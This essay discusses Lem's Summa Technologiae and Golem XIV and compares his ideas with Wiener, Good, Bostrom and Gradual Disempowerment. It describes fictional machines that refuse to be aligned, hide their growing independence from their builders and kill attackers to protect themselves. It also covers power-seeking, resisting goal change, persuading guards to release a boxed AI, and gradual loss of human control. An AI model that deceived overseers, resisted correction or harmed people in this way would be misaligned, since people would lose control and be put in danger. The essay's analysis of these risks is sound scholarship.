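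In 2023, Golem XII measures a general's intelligence and refuses to work with him. Its successor, Golem XIV, tells a staff meeting that it has no interest in the Pentagon's doctrine or in America's position in the world, and it doesn't change its mind when the staff threaten to dismantle it. Another machine, Honest Annie, stops answering, and a third recommends universal disarmament. The programme has cost $276 billion, and the machines it produced have turned out to be philosophers. Brown describes this in current terms as Golem refusing to be aligned.

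The machine that steers society in the *Summa* does harm by pursuing its target too well, whereas Golem abandons its target. Golem later says it refused because the strategy was futile, not because it hated evil. It reasons that if it made atomic weapons impossible, people would go back to the weapons they had before.

A witness at the official inquiry concludes that the highest intelligence cannot be the humblest slave. The argument is weak, because a machine that can question its orders may still obey them, just as a father can learn that evolution gave him his love for his children and still love them. Lem shows one machine that questioned its orders and stopped obeying, but he gives no reason why a machine could never question its orders and keep obeying.

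The general also complains, as the admiring foreword does not, that Golem told nobody while it was turning itself into something its builders could not control. Golem explained this to a congressional committee by comparing itself to Daedalus, who had not told Minos about certain properties of feathers and wax. In the *Summa*, Lem had dismissed the fear of a revolt on the grounds that machines lack ambition, but Golem rebels without wanting to rule anyone.

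### A mind with nobody in it

Philosophers ask Golem why it says "I" although it claims to be Nobody. It answers that it is an intelligence and not an intelligent person, just as water is not the same kind of thing as the Amazon. Lem had used the name No One in the *Summa* to make the point that people who follow a machine's advice have no ruler to resist. In Golem's second lecture, he adds a theory of how a mind can be nobody.

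Golem says that in animals the drive to survive came before intelligence, which developed to serve it. Intelligence therefore need not serve survival. A fixed personality would tie a mind to a few narrow concerns, so the more intelligent a mind is, the less of a person it is. Golem can imitate any personality it likes, and it shows emotions only to help people understand it better.

The history of animals shows that a creature can want to survive without being very intelligent. It doesn't show that something can be very intelligent without wanting anything, which is what Golem's argument requires. Something must still make Golem choose one problem over another. According to the foreword, Golem shares one trait with people, curiosity, which is already a want. Curiosity also gives Golem a reason to stay switched on, just as having to keep a steel mill running gives a machine one.

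Golem also raises a problem for Lem's own test of consciousness. In "The Ghost in the Machine", he had treated humanlike conversation as a sure sign of a conscious mind. Golem converses brilliantly and doesn't deny being conscious. It says that it can see into itself more clearly than through glass. But its warmth is an act, and a judge who decided from its tone that it was fond of him would be wrong. Conversation is therefore at best a poor guide to what kind of mind is talking.

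### Zones of silence

In the *Summa* Lem expected a series of ever stronger amplifiers, and admitted in a note that some law of nature might limit them. Golem replaces this single limit with many. It compares a growing mind to a balloon rising through successive layers of cloud, or "zones of silence". In each zone, the mind's old functions fail before new ones can replace them. Natural evolution can't take a species through a zone because the creatures inside it would not survive, so the human brain stopped below the first one. Golem got through by dividing itself into two parts, one of which rebuilt the other.

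A mind below a zone cannot tell whether it will get through or get stuck. Golem prepared an emergency routine to revive itself if it got stuck, and learned afterwards that the routine could not have worked. Golem XIII, which the factory rejected for a "schizophrenic defect", had gone in by a different route and never come out. The risks also accumulate, so a mind with a 90 per cent chance of getting through each zone has only about a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten. Honest Annie is one zone above Golem, and Golem finds her about as hard to talk to as people find Golem.

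Golem compares this with Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent set of axioms that a machine could list, and that is rich enough for arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. Likewise, Golem says, there are forms of intelligence that no series of small steps can reach. But the theorem is about proofs, and it implies nothing about how brains or machines can grow. Golem admits that it does not know why the barriers exist. Still, the idea is a useful correction to the general's chain reaction, because it allows for growth that starts well and then stops.

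In another piece in the same collection, a prospectus for an encyclopedia of the future, Lem puts a number on the gap between Golem and people. One sentence in a language that Golem uses would take about 135 years to say in a human language. At 150 words a minute, nonstop, that is more than ten billion words. The king in the *Summa* found even a few large books too much, so this adviser would not have helped him either.

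### Three roads for people

Golem's first lecture gives an unflattering account of human beings. Golem argues that organisms exist only to pass on the genetic code, and that evolution's designs have got worse. For example, an alga lives directly on sunlight, while an eagle lives on mice, which live on plants. Golem describes human intelligence as a makeshift replacement for instincts that our ancestors lost.

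Golem then describes three possible futures. In the first, people accept gifts from a higher intelligence, but "only the fruits", because the knowledge itself will not fit into their minds. They are then like children who never grow up. In the second, people rebuild themselves into something more intelligent, and so stop being human. In the third, they stay as they are and stagnate, knowing what they are missing.

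The first road closely resembles information farming, which Lem had recommended in the *Summa*. An information farmer is content to pick the apples without knowing how the tree makes them. Lem wrote in the *Summa* that this lets a civilisation win its game against nature, but in Golem's fable a traveller who takes the same road forfeits his head.

Lem did not agree with everything he had Golem say. According to Lem.pl's *Votum separatum*, he remarked while writing the book that he was typing the most brash things anyone could think, and had put them into a computer's "iron mouth". In a later comment he accepted, in a milder form, Golem's view that humans are an accident and that organisms serve the genetic code. He noted that he had published this idea three years before Richard Dawkins, though biologists such as George Williams had laid the groundwork in the 1960s. He did not share Golem's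 opinion that human emotions and the morality of the Gospels are redundant. He also said that nobody could seriously propose that people "abandon the human being". That rules out the second road, but he doesn't say which of the other two he would take.

### Honest Annie and the flies

In its first lecture Golem promises that if people try to smash a thinking machine, it will not counterattack or even defend itself. Lem undermines this promise in the afterword, where terrorists plan to destroy Golem and Honest Annie with a lorry full of dynamite. First the brakes jam, and later a radio transmitter fails. Then two organisers get meningitis, others are burned in a fire, and finally an explosion kills four. Each accident happens farther from the machines than the one before.

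Richard Popp, the scientist who tells the story, can't prove that Annie was responsible, but he believes she was. In his account, she had nothing against the terrorists and swatted them because they were bothering her, as a man at his desk might swat flies.

This is Lem's most serious departure from the *Summa*. Annie seems no more selfish or power-hungry than the machines in that book, yet four people died because they interrupted something she wanted to get on with. Golem is more considerate, but only because it has calculated that using force on humanity is senseless, and it might have concluded otherwise.

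A few hours after its last lecture, Golem falls silent for good. Popp thinks it left with Annie. Neither could develop further on Earth, and Golem had concluded that it was futile to help people who defend themselves against help.

### What Lem took back

Lem later gave up fiction. *Kybernétés’ Skeptical Shadow*, an essay for the centenary of his birth, asks why he went on writing about the same subjects only in theoretical and philosophical works. In 1984 he added an afterword to the *Summa*, "Twenty Years Later". "Thirty Years Later", the 1991 article in which he reopened his quarrel with Kołakowski, became the second afterword. In a passage from it quoted by Brown, Lem says that he had not been sure what he was trying to accomplish and that even the overall structure had eluded him. He is describing there how he wrote the book, and he doesn't withdraw any of his claims about machines.

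In the essays he collected in 1996 as *Tajemnica chińskiego pokoju* ("The Mystery of the Chinese Room"), Lem had come to doubt that talking like a person was enough to prove a mind. He could give up this test and still believe in thinking machines. But without it, the scrapyard owner in the *Summa*, who wanted to know whether scrapping a machine would kill someone, can't find out by talking to the machine.

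Lem made his plainest admission of error in a short statement on his website: "I was wrong in the assumption that we would soon create artificial intelligence." He withdraws only his prediction of when it would happen. He doesn't say that such machines are impossible, or that his reasons for expecting them were bad.

Lem also says that the hero of the *Summa* is a "Constructor", a perfectly rational being, and that he had not asked whether investors would put up the large sums required or how people would use the new methods to satisfy their "penchant for evil". He is discussing biotechnology, but both questions apply just as well to intelligent machines. Majewski also finds an assumption of rationality in Lem's picture of human beings, which Majewski considers utopian.

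The omission is most damaging where the *Summa* relies on somebody's restraint. Lem concludes that people could build the Ruler but shouldn't. A perfectly rational and well-meaning Constructor who accepts his argument will stop, but a dictator may want a machine that enforces its decisions. The omission matters much less in the story of the tooth medicine, where nobody intends the harm. Adding people who do intend harm would only strengthen Lem's case.

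Lem had filled both gaps in *Golem XIV*. In that book, private firms win the contracts, and the army and navy compete for the machines. Golem also describes a biological weapon made of inhaled particles it calls telegenes, which replace one chosen gene in people's reproductive cells. Nothing happens at first, but after three generations average intelligence may fall so far that the nation's culture collapses, and nobody suspects an attack. An enemy uses telegenes to lower average intelligence, whereas in the *Summa* it might fall because a machine was trying to keep living standards steady.

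### Was he only too early?

Lem died in 2006, when it was reasonable to think he had been too optimistic. Twenty years later his admission looks premature. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved results that specialists had worked on for years, and at first almost nobody understood the proofs. That was 62 years after the *Summa*. Lem had given science between thirty and seventy years before it ran out of people, and had allowed cybernetics at least a hundred to catch up with evolution. (Golem XIV starts work in about 2025, which is a striking coincidence but not much evidence of foresight, because Lem gives no reason for choosing that date.)

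Besides the timing, Lem was wrong to think that nobody would have a reason to build machines in the image of people, since developers later trained language models on what people had written. Golem is a better guess. It jokes that it descends from Turing's machine on its father's side and from a library on its mother's, which describes a language model quite well. Like Golem, a language model can take on many characters. Golem insists that its human voice is a mask over something quite unlike a person. Whether that is true of language models is an open question, and what they say is not enough to settle it.

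Lem also misjudged who would build the machines. In the *Summa* scientists need them, and in *Golem XIV* the army wants them, but the leading models of 2026 come from companies that sell them to the public. These companies have found the investors that Lem wondered about. In *Golem XIV*, Golem and its relatives cost $276 billion. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, made capital investments of well over that amount in 2025 alone, much of it in computing for AI, though a dollar bought several times as much when Lem chose his figure. Commercial pressure also affects how the machines behave, because few customers would pay for a computer that, like Golem, lectures them on the failures of evolution and then stops answering. A machine as indifferent as Golem would fail product testing unless it hid its indifference as well as Golem hid its growing independence from its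 builders.

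## How do Lem's arguments compare with English-language arguments about superintelligence?

Several English-speaking writers reached conclusions close to Lem's, some of them before he wrote the *Summa*. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener argued that machines can exceed some of their designers' limits, and that this makes them both useful and dangerous. He returned to the subject in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book on cybernetics and religion. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, predicted an "explosion" of machine intelligence. He described it briefly in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a printed IBM lecture, and at more length in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

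Two later works contain much of the modern argument. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is mostly about a machine that far exceeds human ability in virtually every field and has a goal its makers got wrong. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, is about a society that loses control bit by bit, without any machine trying to seize it.

| | Lem (1964) | Wiener | Good | Bostrom | Kulveit and colleagues |
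|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will people understand the machine? | They needn't, and perhaps can't | Yes, but maybe too late | Only partly | Not well enough to be sure of its goals | The argument doesn't depend on it |
| Will machines design better machines? | He never says so directly | He expects machines to improve their own strategies | Yes, explosively | Yes, probably fast | The argument doesn't depend on it |
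| What will the machine want? | Nothing for itself | Whatever people told it, taken literally | To serve people, if they give it that aim | Almost anything, with power as a means | No machine has to want power |
| How do people come to harm? | Through side effects and trusted advice | Through fast, literal obedience | The machines handle the explosion badly | A capable machine pursues the wrong goal | Institutions stop needing people |
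| What is the remedy? | Use machines for models and advice | Think ahead, and keep up with the machine | Give it the right aim and slow the transition | Limit its powers and shape its goals | Track and protect human influence |

### Machines that outrun their makers

Wiener wanted to refute the belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. His evidence was a program for playing draughts (checkers). A simple draughts program gives fixed weights to things like captured pieces and freedom of movement, then picks the move with the highest score. A learning program also stops from time to time to review earlier games and work out which weights would have matched the wins best. After ten to twenty hours of this, Wiener reported, such a machine could clearly outplay the person who had programmed it.

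The draughts machine was an ordinary computer following written rules, and it had already overtaken its programmer, though only at one game. This is a difficulty for Lem, who wrote in 1964 that a machine's program limits its intelligence, and who turned to chemistry and living cells to escape that limit.

Wiener was more hopeful than Lem about understanding such machines. He thought people could probably understand any machine they built sooner or later, but perhaps long after it had finished its task. He compared this to a driver who sees the wall too late to brake. He also described patients with locomotor ataxia, who have sound muscles but cannot stand because their nerves do not signal where their limbs are. Someone who can switch a machine off is just as helpless if they can't tell whether it needs stopping. Lem's advisory board has the same problem with its safety brake, but more time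 would not always help the board, because Lem thought no human mind could ever hold some machine theories.

The machine proofs of October 2026 fit Wiener's account better, because researchers were simplifying one of them within days. But a theory of society with thousands of variables might well be as unreadable as Lem feared.

Good was closer to Lem. In his IBM lecture of December 1958, he said that engineers might copy the structure of the brain without understanding it, and that starting with random connections might solve some design problems "by simply evading them". Lem's cyberneticist similarly jumps the ditch without calculating anything first. By 1965 Good expected a large artificial neural network to learn what words mean through reward and punishment, much as a child does, so its designers would not need a full theory of meaning.

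Good and Lem disagreed about evolution. Good called it "extremely wasteful and blind" and thought people could select more intelligently. Lem admired it. In a passage Brown quotes, he prefers the language of heredity to human language because "it constructs philosophers, while ours constructs only philosophies."

Good's picture of the first such machine was also more accurate than Lem's. He thought it would need great skill with ordinary language, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. He thought it might also translate, and write good prose and poetry at high speed. He wrote that people would probably build it in their own image, whereas Lem thought nobody would have a reason to.

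Good's answer to a similar argument also applies to Lem's comparison with the alchemists' gold. In August 1962 the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on British television that it was pointless to build a machine as intelligent as a man, because there was an easier way to make human brains. Good replied that anyone who could build one could probably build a far more intelligent machine for twice the cost. The factor of two is a guess, but he was right that a human-level machine could be worth building as a step towards a better one.

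### Did Lem predict an intelligence explosion?

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. This would cause an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough" to explain how to control it.

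If a machine designed by people can design a better machine than the best that people have managed, it can design one better than itself. If its successor is a better designer again, that machine can design a better third one by the same reasoning, and so on.

The argument does not show how large the improvements will be. Suppose the first redesign improves the machine by 10 per cent and each later one achieves half the percentage gain of the one before. Every machine is then better than its predecessor, but none is more than 22 per cent better than the first.

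Bostrom makes this question more precise. In his account, a machine's intelligence, *I*, grows at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it, *O*, divided by the difficulty of improving it further, *R*, so d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*. Once the machine does nearly all the work of improving itself, *O* grows in proportion to *I*. Intelligence then grows exponentially if *R* stays constant, but only linearly if *R* also grows in proportion to *I*. Bostrom thought a fast rise was more likely than a slow one, partly because a machine might suddenly be able to use a lot of spare computing power or read most of what people had written.

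Lem's figures on scientific discovery bear on *R*, although he did not use them that way. By his count, eight times as many scientists made only twice as many discoveries. If research into machine intelligence became harder at the same rate, the intelligence explosion would be much slower than Good expected.

Lem had most of the ideas he needed for Good's argument but did not make it in the *Summa*. In "The Big Game" he writes of building ever greater amplifiers that would quickly leave scientists behind, but he does not say that one amplifier would build the next. In "The Black Box" he mentions black boxes that might become creators of technology, then says he has no ambition to fantasise about them. The regulators in "Doubts and Antinomies" evolve, but only their share of control over society grows.

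"Doubts and Antinomies" is also where Lem asks whether machines can think beyond human limits. He considers three answers:

- They can't. Perhaps people have already reached the highest possible intelligence without knowing it, or perhaps only natural evolution on a whole planet can produce a mind like ours. Lem finds this very improbable but does not rule it out.
- They can, but only as a mathematics teacher goes beyond the pupils. Children can follow Euclid's geometry although they would never have invented it, so people could follow what the machines were doing and stay in control. Lem rejects this.
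- They can also go beyond anything that people are able to follow. Lem thinks that this is what remains once the second answer fails.

These arguments differ from Good's because they concern how far machines can get ahead of people, not what a machine could do with its lead. Lem does find a weakness in Good's condition that the machine should tell us how to control it. The advice would have to be simple enough for people to follow, and Lem doubts that such a machine could always make it that simple. People would also need a reason to trust the advice. It may be false unless the machine is already docile, in which case people hardly need it. The best time to ask is while the machine is still weak enough for people to check its answers.

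The general's chain reaction in Lem's *Golem XIV* resembles Good's intelligence explosion, but it dates from 1973, eight years after Good's paper.

### What would the machine want?

Lem and Bostrom agree that a machine need not have human motives. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine might have no goal except making paperclips. Lem argues from a similar premise that people need not fear a machine revolt, because only persons can be selfish or want power.

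Bostrom's next step has no real counterpart in the *Summa*. He argues that machines with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue some of the same means. A machine built to make paperclips can make more of them if it stays switched on, prevents people from changing its goal, becomes more intelligent and acquires more materials. It would seek power because power helps it make paperclips. Lem ruled out a love of power for its own sake but overlooked the possibility that a machine would seek power to achieve some other goal.

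Lem came close to noticing this in "Doubts and Antinomies", where the regulators take over one area of human life after another. He says this may look to people like "greed", but that it happens because a more complex society needs more regulation. Bostrom's argument supplies a second explanation. A machine that has to keep living standards high might press for control of energy, then research, then schools, because each would help it do so more reliably. In the early stages, people could not easily tell whether the machine was pressing for control or society was handing it over.

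Wiener compared intelligent machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent enough to help and completely obedient, and Wiener thought these aims conflicted. He imagined how often an enslaved Greek philosopher must have dominated a less intelligent Roman master. A witness in *Golem XIV* says much the same about machines. Bostrom's view of goals casts doubt on the general rule, because an intelligent machine could in principle have obedience as its final goal, whereas the philosopher had wanted other things before he was enslaved.

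Good mentions a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He thought this would hardly matter, since the machine could improve itself by adding new equipment. Bostrom's argument makes the refusal more plausible, because any machine with a goal has a reason not to build a successor with a different goal. That could slow an intelligence explosion, at least until the machine learned to pass on its goal intact.

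### Wishes that come true

In Wiener's example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, and it makes so many unsaleable bottles that it bankrupts him before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener compares such machines to the magic in old tales such as "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener concludes that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

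Lem openly borrowed from Wiener here. In "The Morality of Homeostats" he credits Wiener with a chapter in the new edition of *Cybernetics* on the unpredictable results of such regulators. Lem's steel mill, which ruins the economy by doing its job too well, closely resembles Wiener's bottle factory.

The tooth medicine example raises a different problem from the factory owner's bad order, whose result anyone could have seen by visiting the warehouse. Lem's machine had a sensible target and published its plans, but it did not know how the plans worked. Wiener feared that a machine would act too fast for people to stop it, whereas Lem's machine works so slowly that the people who approved the plan may be dead before anyone sees the harm.

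In Bostrom's examples, the machine knows what it is doing. If people tell it to make them smile, it may paralyse their faces into permanent smiles. If they tell it to make them happy, it may put electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains. It may understand that they meant something else, but its goal is still the one they gave it.

This difference affects the remedy. Lem's machine harms people out of ignorance, so better information about genes would have let it warn the board. Bostrom's machine would use the same information to choose its method, and might not warn the board if it expected an objection. Lem's economic regulator could be much less intelligent than the people it governs, provided it was good at finding correlations, so his most famous warning is not really about superintelligence. His case is more useful for judging limited systems than for judging Good's ultraintelligent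 machine.

### Losing control without a fight

*Gradual Disempowerment* is the later work closest to Lem's account of the Regulator, a machine that only advises. In both, people hand over one task after another because machines do them better. No one takes power by force, and people may keep the formal right to decide long after they have stopped using it.

Kulveit and colleagues rely on a different mechanism. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that gets four-fifths of its revenue from taxes on wages has a strong reason to listen to workers, because a general strike can ruin it. If machines do most of the work and those taxes supply only a twentieth of its revenue, the government can wait until the strikers give up. Culture may also change once machines produce most of what people read and watch,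 and people talk to machines more than to each other. These losses of influence can reinforce one another, because companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to change the laws that protect workers.

Lem avoids much of this by assuming that his Regulator keeps aiming at human welfare, so people lose control but still get good advice. Kulveit and colleagues do not assume that anything keeps aiming at human welfare, which makes their version more worrying. Their version also does not need Lem's Planetary Coordinator, since thousands of separate firms and ministries could produce the same result if each replaced people wherever that was to its advantage.

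Six decades earlier, Lem made the political point that people can lose control of their society even when no machine wants to take it. But he was not the first either. In *Erewhon* (1872), the English novelist Samuel Butler described people becoming so dependent on machines that the servant imperceptibly becomes the master. Wiener cites Butler's fears in his article and says that machines that can think to some extent have made those fears more realistic.

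Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.* gives a reason people might want to give up control that Lem's account lacks. Wiener describes "gadget worshippers", who like machines partly because they can blame a machine for a dangerous decision. In Lem's account, people defer to the machine only because they have learned that it is usually right. Wiener also writes, in a passage reprinted by The Marginalian (2019), that machines may help us only if we meet great demands on our honesty and intelligence, and that the future will be a struggle against the limits of our intelligence, "not a comfortable hammock".

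### Remedies and rivals

Lem's *Summa* is weakest on what the builders should do. He shows that no list of rules in the machine's "axiomatic kernel" could cover every bad result and concludes that people should keep the decisions for themselves, but then argues that they probably won't manage to. In his IBM lecture, Good at least said that the builders should give machines "the aim of serving human beings", though he did not say how. He also supported work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because it would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

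Like Lem, Bostrom doubts that anyone can write down everything people value, but he goes on to ask whether a machine could work it out instead. Its goal might be to do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. This avoids the need for a complete list, but people who disagree now may still disagree when they know more. As a safeguard, Bostrom considers limiting what the machine can do, such as by cutting it off from the outside world or installing tripwires that shut it down if it misbehaves. Neither is safe by itself. For example, a machine that can talk to its guards may persuade them to let it out.

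Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have and using laws or taxes to stop machines from displacing them too much. Lem would presumably have expected such laws to fail in the same way as his ban on machines that people cannot check. The laws may be easier to keep than a complete ban because a country could adjust them as it learned more, but it would still lose something by keeping them if its rivals did not.

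Lem's example of rival steel mills shows that he understood competition between users of machines, but he says much less about competition between builders. Bostrom describes teams racing to build the first superintelligence, each with a reason to skimp on safety because caution could let another team win. Lem does depict an arms race between the superpowers in *Golem XIV*, but the American project fails because its machines lose interest in war, which might have happened even if the builders had been more careful.

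### Influence or coincidence?

Lem had read Wiener and Ashby, and cites both in the *Summa*. He could not have used Good's long paper, which came out in 1965. Good finished its first draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964, so he was working on it while Lem was writing in Kraków. Good's lecture had been available as an IBM research report since June 1959, but nothing in the *Summa* suggests that Lem had seen it.

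Good asks whether a machine could feel pain, and whether it would be right to dismantle an ultraintelligent machine when it became obsolete. Lem asks almost the same thing about his machine on its way to the scrapyard. This similarity is a coincidence. Both men knew the cybernetic literature and took science fiction seriously, so each could have thought of the question without the other. The idea of machines that improve on themselves was also circulating. In 1952 the American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch had written that a learning machine able to build others could make them better adapted to their surroundings.

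Later English-language writers usually trace the idea of runaway machine intelligence to Good. Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes Good's definition at length. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, begin with Good and then name Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, which discusses Bostrom's book, also credits Good with the idea. The computer scientist Stuart Russell draws on Wiener, whose sentence about the purpose put into the machine he quotes in *Human Compatible* (2019).

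There is no good evidence that the *Summa* influenced any of these writers, and few of them could have read it before 2013. Some English-language authors did use Lem's fiction. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett reprinted "Non Serviam" and two of the robot tales in *The Mind's I* (1981), an anthology on minds and selves, and the game designer Will Wright has named one of those tales as an inspiration for *SimCity*. But these stories are about simulated people and whether anyone may mistreat them, and they do not contain Lem's arguments about intelligence amplifiers or machine government.

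Lem's work did not lead to the English-language debate, so he was not its forerunner in that sense. Brown makes a weaker claim, that Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop, and admits that the *Summa* had hardly reached English-speaking readers until now. That claim has problems too. The *Summa* contains many predictions, and a reader in 2026 can pick out the ones that resemble neural networks and ignore the ones about ciliates. Lem's view that results matter more than understanding describes current practice, but Good's IBM lecture had already covered Rosenblatt's perceptrons in more technical detail than Lem would. Lem also did not make the two arguments that Bostrom's book most depends on, that machines could improve themselves explosively and that they would seek power as a means to their goals.

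Lem's arguments compare best with Wiener's and Good's on machine government, where he worked out details that they did not address. Wiener wrote that a machine could carry out a badly chosen purpose, and Good wrote that an intelligence explosion might end in utopia or extermination. Lem explained how machine government could go wrong even with a decent purpose, published plans and a human veto.

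## How did English-language readers find the book, and how do they read it now?

English-language readers had to wait 49 years for the whole *Summa*. The University of Minnesota Press published Lem in Joanna Zylinska's translation in April 2013, in a series called Electronic Mediations, and added a paperback in March 2014. A Russian translation had been available since 1968, and Hungarian and German ones had followed in the 1970s. (Sources disagree about the German date, which is usually given as 1976.)

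Lem kept revising the Polish text. The New Inquiry's *The Art of Conjecturing*, a review of the translation, counts two editions in 1964, one in 1967 and a fourth in 1974. Leś calls the expanded 1984 Lublin edition the fourth, which makes sense if the two from 1964 count as one. Zylinska translated the 1974 text, so English readers do not get "Art and Technology", the chapter Lem cut after Kołakowski's review, or the afterwords he wrote in 1984 and 1991.

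The notes to the translation do not trace Lem's changes from one edition to the next, so anyone who uses the English text to show what Lem foresaw in 1964 may unknowingly cite a sentence from 1967 or 1974.

Before 2013, English readers had only fragments of the book, translated independently by the literary scholar Peter Swirski and the German software developer Frank Prengel. Swirski also included "Thirty Years Later", in which Lem boasts that his predictions had come true, in *A Stanislaw Lem Reader* (1997). English readers could therefore read that essay sixteen years before they could read most of the predictions. *Dialogi* took even longer to appear in English, and SF Encyclopedia dates Peter Butko's translation to 2021.

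### Why English came so late

Lem was partly responsible. The American critic N. Katherine Hayles, whom Leś quotes, says that Lem responded to a proposal for a translation with bluster and doubted that American translators could do the job. She suspects that he also wanted the kind of money Hollywood pays for the film rights to a blockbuster. But Lem complained in an interview that nobody in the West except the Germans had dared to translate the book.

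American publishers had little reason to pay much. Rottensteiner (2021) recalls in *For a few dollars more* that Lem's hardcovers sold at most 3,000 to 4,000 copies in the United States, and fewer if they were not science fiction. In 1994 Harcourt offered $20,000 to renew its rights to five of his books, which were already in English. The *Summa* would have needed a translator for more than 400 pages and would probably have sold fewer copies.

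Rottensteiner was Lem's agent until they fell out over that contract, and Lem later sued him and lost, so he is not a neutral witness. But poor sales reflect badly on the agent who placed the books, so he had no obvious motive to understate them. He also says that no new English translation of a Lem book appeared between the break and Lem's death in 2006. Even if the break was the cause, it accounts for only twelve of the 49 years, and weak sales better explain the earlier decades. A university press can publish a book that only a few thousand people will buy, but Lem had no university post, and so no colleagues whose job was to take an interest.

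### What the delay cost

Prisco, in *Stanisław Lem's Summa Technologiae portrays a grim and sober singularity*, suggests that if the book had come out in English straight away, people might still be using Lem's coinages, calling virtual reality "phantomatics" and what Google does "ariadnology", after Ariadne, whose thread led Theseus out of the labyrinth. "Phantomatics" might have caught on, because "virtual reality" became common only in the late 1980s. "Intellectronics" would have struggled, since John McCarthy and his colleagues had already used "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal.

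The loss of influence is easier to document than the loss of words. Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control* (1994) is about machines modeled on living things, one of the *Summa*'s main subjects. But according to Leś, Kelly mentions Lem only once, for a short story, and never the *Summa*. When George Dyson published *Darwin Among the Machines*, Lem called it a decent piece of work published thirty years after his own. Leś replies that Dyson was developing an essay Samuel Butler published in 1863, a century before Lem's book.

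The science writer Lee Billings attended the 2007 Singularity Summit in San Francisco, an annual conference about machines overtaking people. In the evenings he read Swirski's and Prengel's fragments of the book, and found that they covered the topics he had been hearing about all day. Billings recalls in *The Book No One Read* (Nautilus, 2014) that very few of the people there knew the book, or even knew Lem.

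That last detail suggests that a translation alone would not have been enough. *Solaris* had been available in English since 1970, translated from the French version, and had been filmed twice. People who had not come across Lem by 2007 would probably not have read his treatise on cybernetics either.

### Reason, intelligence and a bomb

Some choices in the translation affect how modern Lem sounds. Zylinska translates the Polish *Rozum* as "Intelligence", a choice questioned by Olga Kaczmarek, who translated Majewski's monograph into English. *Rozum* is closer to "reason" and includes understanding and good judgement, so a person can do brilliantly on an intelligence test and still lack it.

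The choice matters because Lem also writes about intelligence in the narrower sense, such as when he gives his amplifier an IQ of 10,000. If one English word covers both senses, a reader may assume that a machine that solves problems very well would also know which problems are worth solving. "Intelligence" also makes Lem sound closer to Good and Bostrom than he was. But "reason" has drawbacks too, since it also means a cause or a motive in English, and few people would say that an animal or a thermostat has a little reason.

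Another translation choice makes Lem seem more up to date without affecting his argument. Lem, who measured information in bits, called the information barrier the "megabit bomb", by analogy with a megaton bomb. The English version has "A Megabyte Bomb". Few people outside the computer industry had heard of bytes in 1964, but megabytes have been familiar to computer buyers since the 1980s.

Translators disagree about the style. Hayles, in *Stanisław Lem's Summa Technologiae*, cites Zylinska's view that Lem's prose is so serious that it becomes stilted and awkward. Michael Kandel, who translated much of Lem's fiction, calls the book playful and beautifully written. In Clarke's *Translating Eastern European Science Fiction* (2022), Kandel says that people who read Lem's philosophical works in English would never know how well Lem wrote them. Kandel thinks philosophical prose is harder to translate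 than the puns critics praised him for, and perhaps impossible.

Kandel offers this only as his opinion, but it matters for judging Lem's forecasts, because a reader who misses the tone may take a comic exaggeration for a prediction. Lem's children with tails are clearly a joke with a serious purpose, but it is harder to tell how seriously he meant the IQ of 10,000.

### Grim or too hopeful?

The book reached English readers as a work of media theory. Zylinska was professor of new media and communications at Goldsmiths, University of London, and in the title of her introduction she calls evolution "Not All That Great". That phrase fits the last chapter, where Lem criticises evolution's designs and discusses rebuilding the human body, better than it fits the chapter on intellectronics. Much of the academic discussion that followed came from scholars of literature and media.

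Reviewers were mostly enthusiastic. Lem.pl's *Forgotten Masterwork* quotes *New Scientist*, whose reviewer was amazed by how much Lem had got right. The *Los Angeles Review of Books* focused less on accuracy and described a "fantasia" in which Lem follows certain lines of thought as far as he can.

Prisco and Billings disagree about what sort of future the book describes. Prisco finds in it a "grim, sober" version of the singularity, the point beyond which machine intelligence makes the future unimaginable. He admits that Lem was not enthusiastic about it and suspected that later generations might lose interest in such projects. Billings thinks Lem's great weakness was optimism, because Lem could scarcely accept that people might become complacent and stagnate instead of rising to the challenge.

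Billings relies mainly on a speech from *Golem XIV*, in which the computer says man will save himself by casting off man. He believes Lem was speaking through the computer, but Lem rejected this part of Golem's advice. The *Summa* is also less hopeful than Billings suggests, since one of the three outcomes in "The Big Game" is defeat.

In the Nautilus essay, Billings also treats the information barrier as a limit of the human brain, whereas Lem meant a shortage of scientists. Cleverer brains would overcome that limit, but the shortage would return once they were all busy.

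### The scholars

In November 2013 the journal *Science Fiction Studies* published a group of articles on the translation. Hayles reads the *Summa* as a mirror image of *The Cyberiad*, Lem's book of robot tales, published a year later. Lem wanted scientists to take the *Summa* seriously, so he held back ideas that sounded too much like science fiction, then used them as satire in the tales. She thinks the *Summa* is worth reading today mainly for the ideas that nobody has yet taken up seriously.

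Wittenberg (2013), in *Indecision and Splendid Excess*, argues that Lem never decides how closely technology resembles biological evolution, and that this is a strength. That may be true of the *Summa* as literature, but its argument requires Lem to decide, because he relies on the resemblance when he claims that engineers could produce a brain without understanding it.

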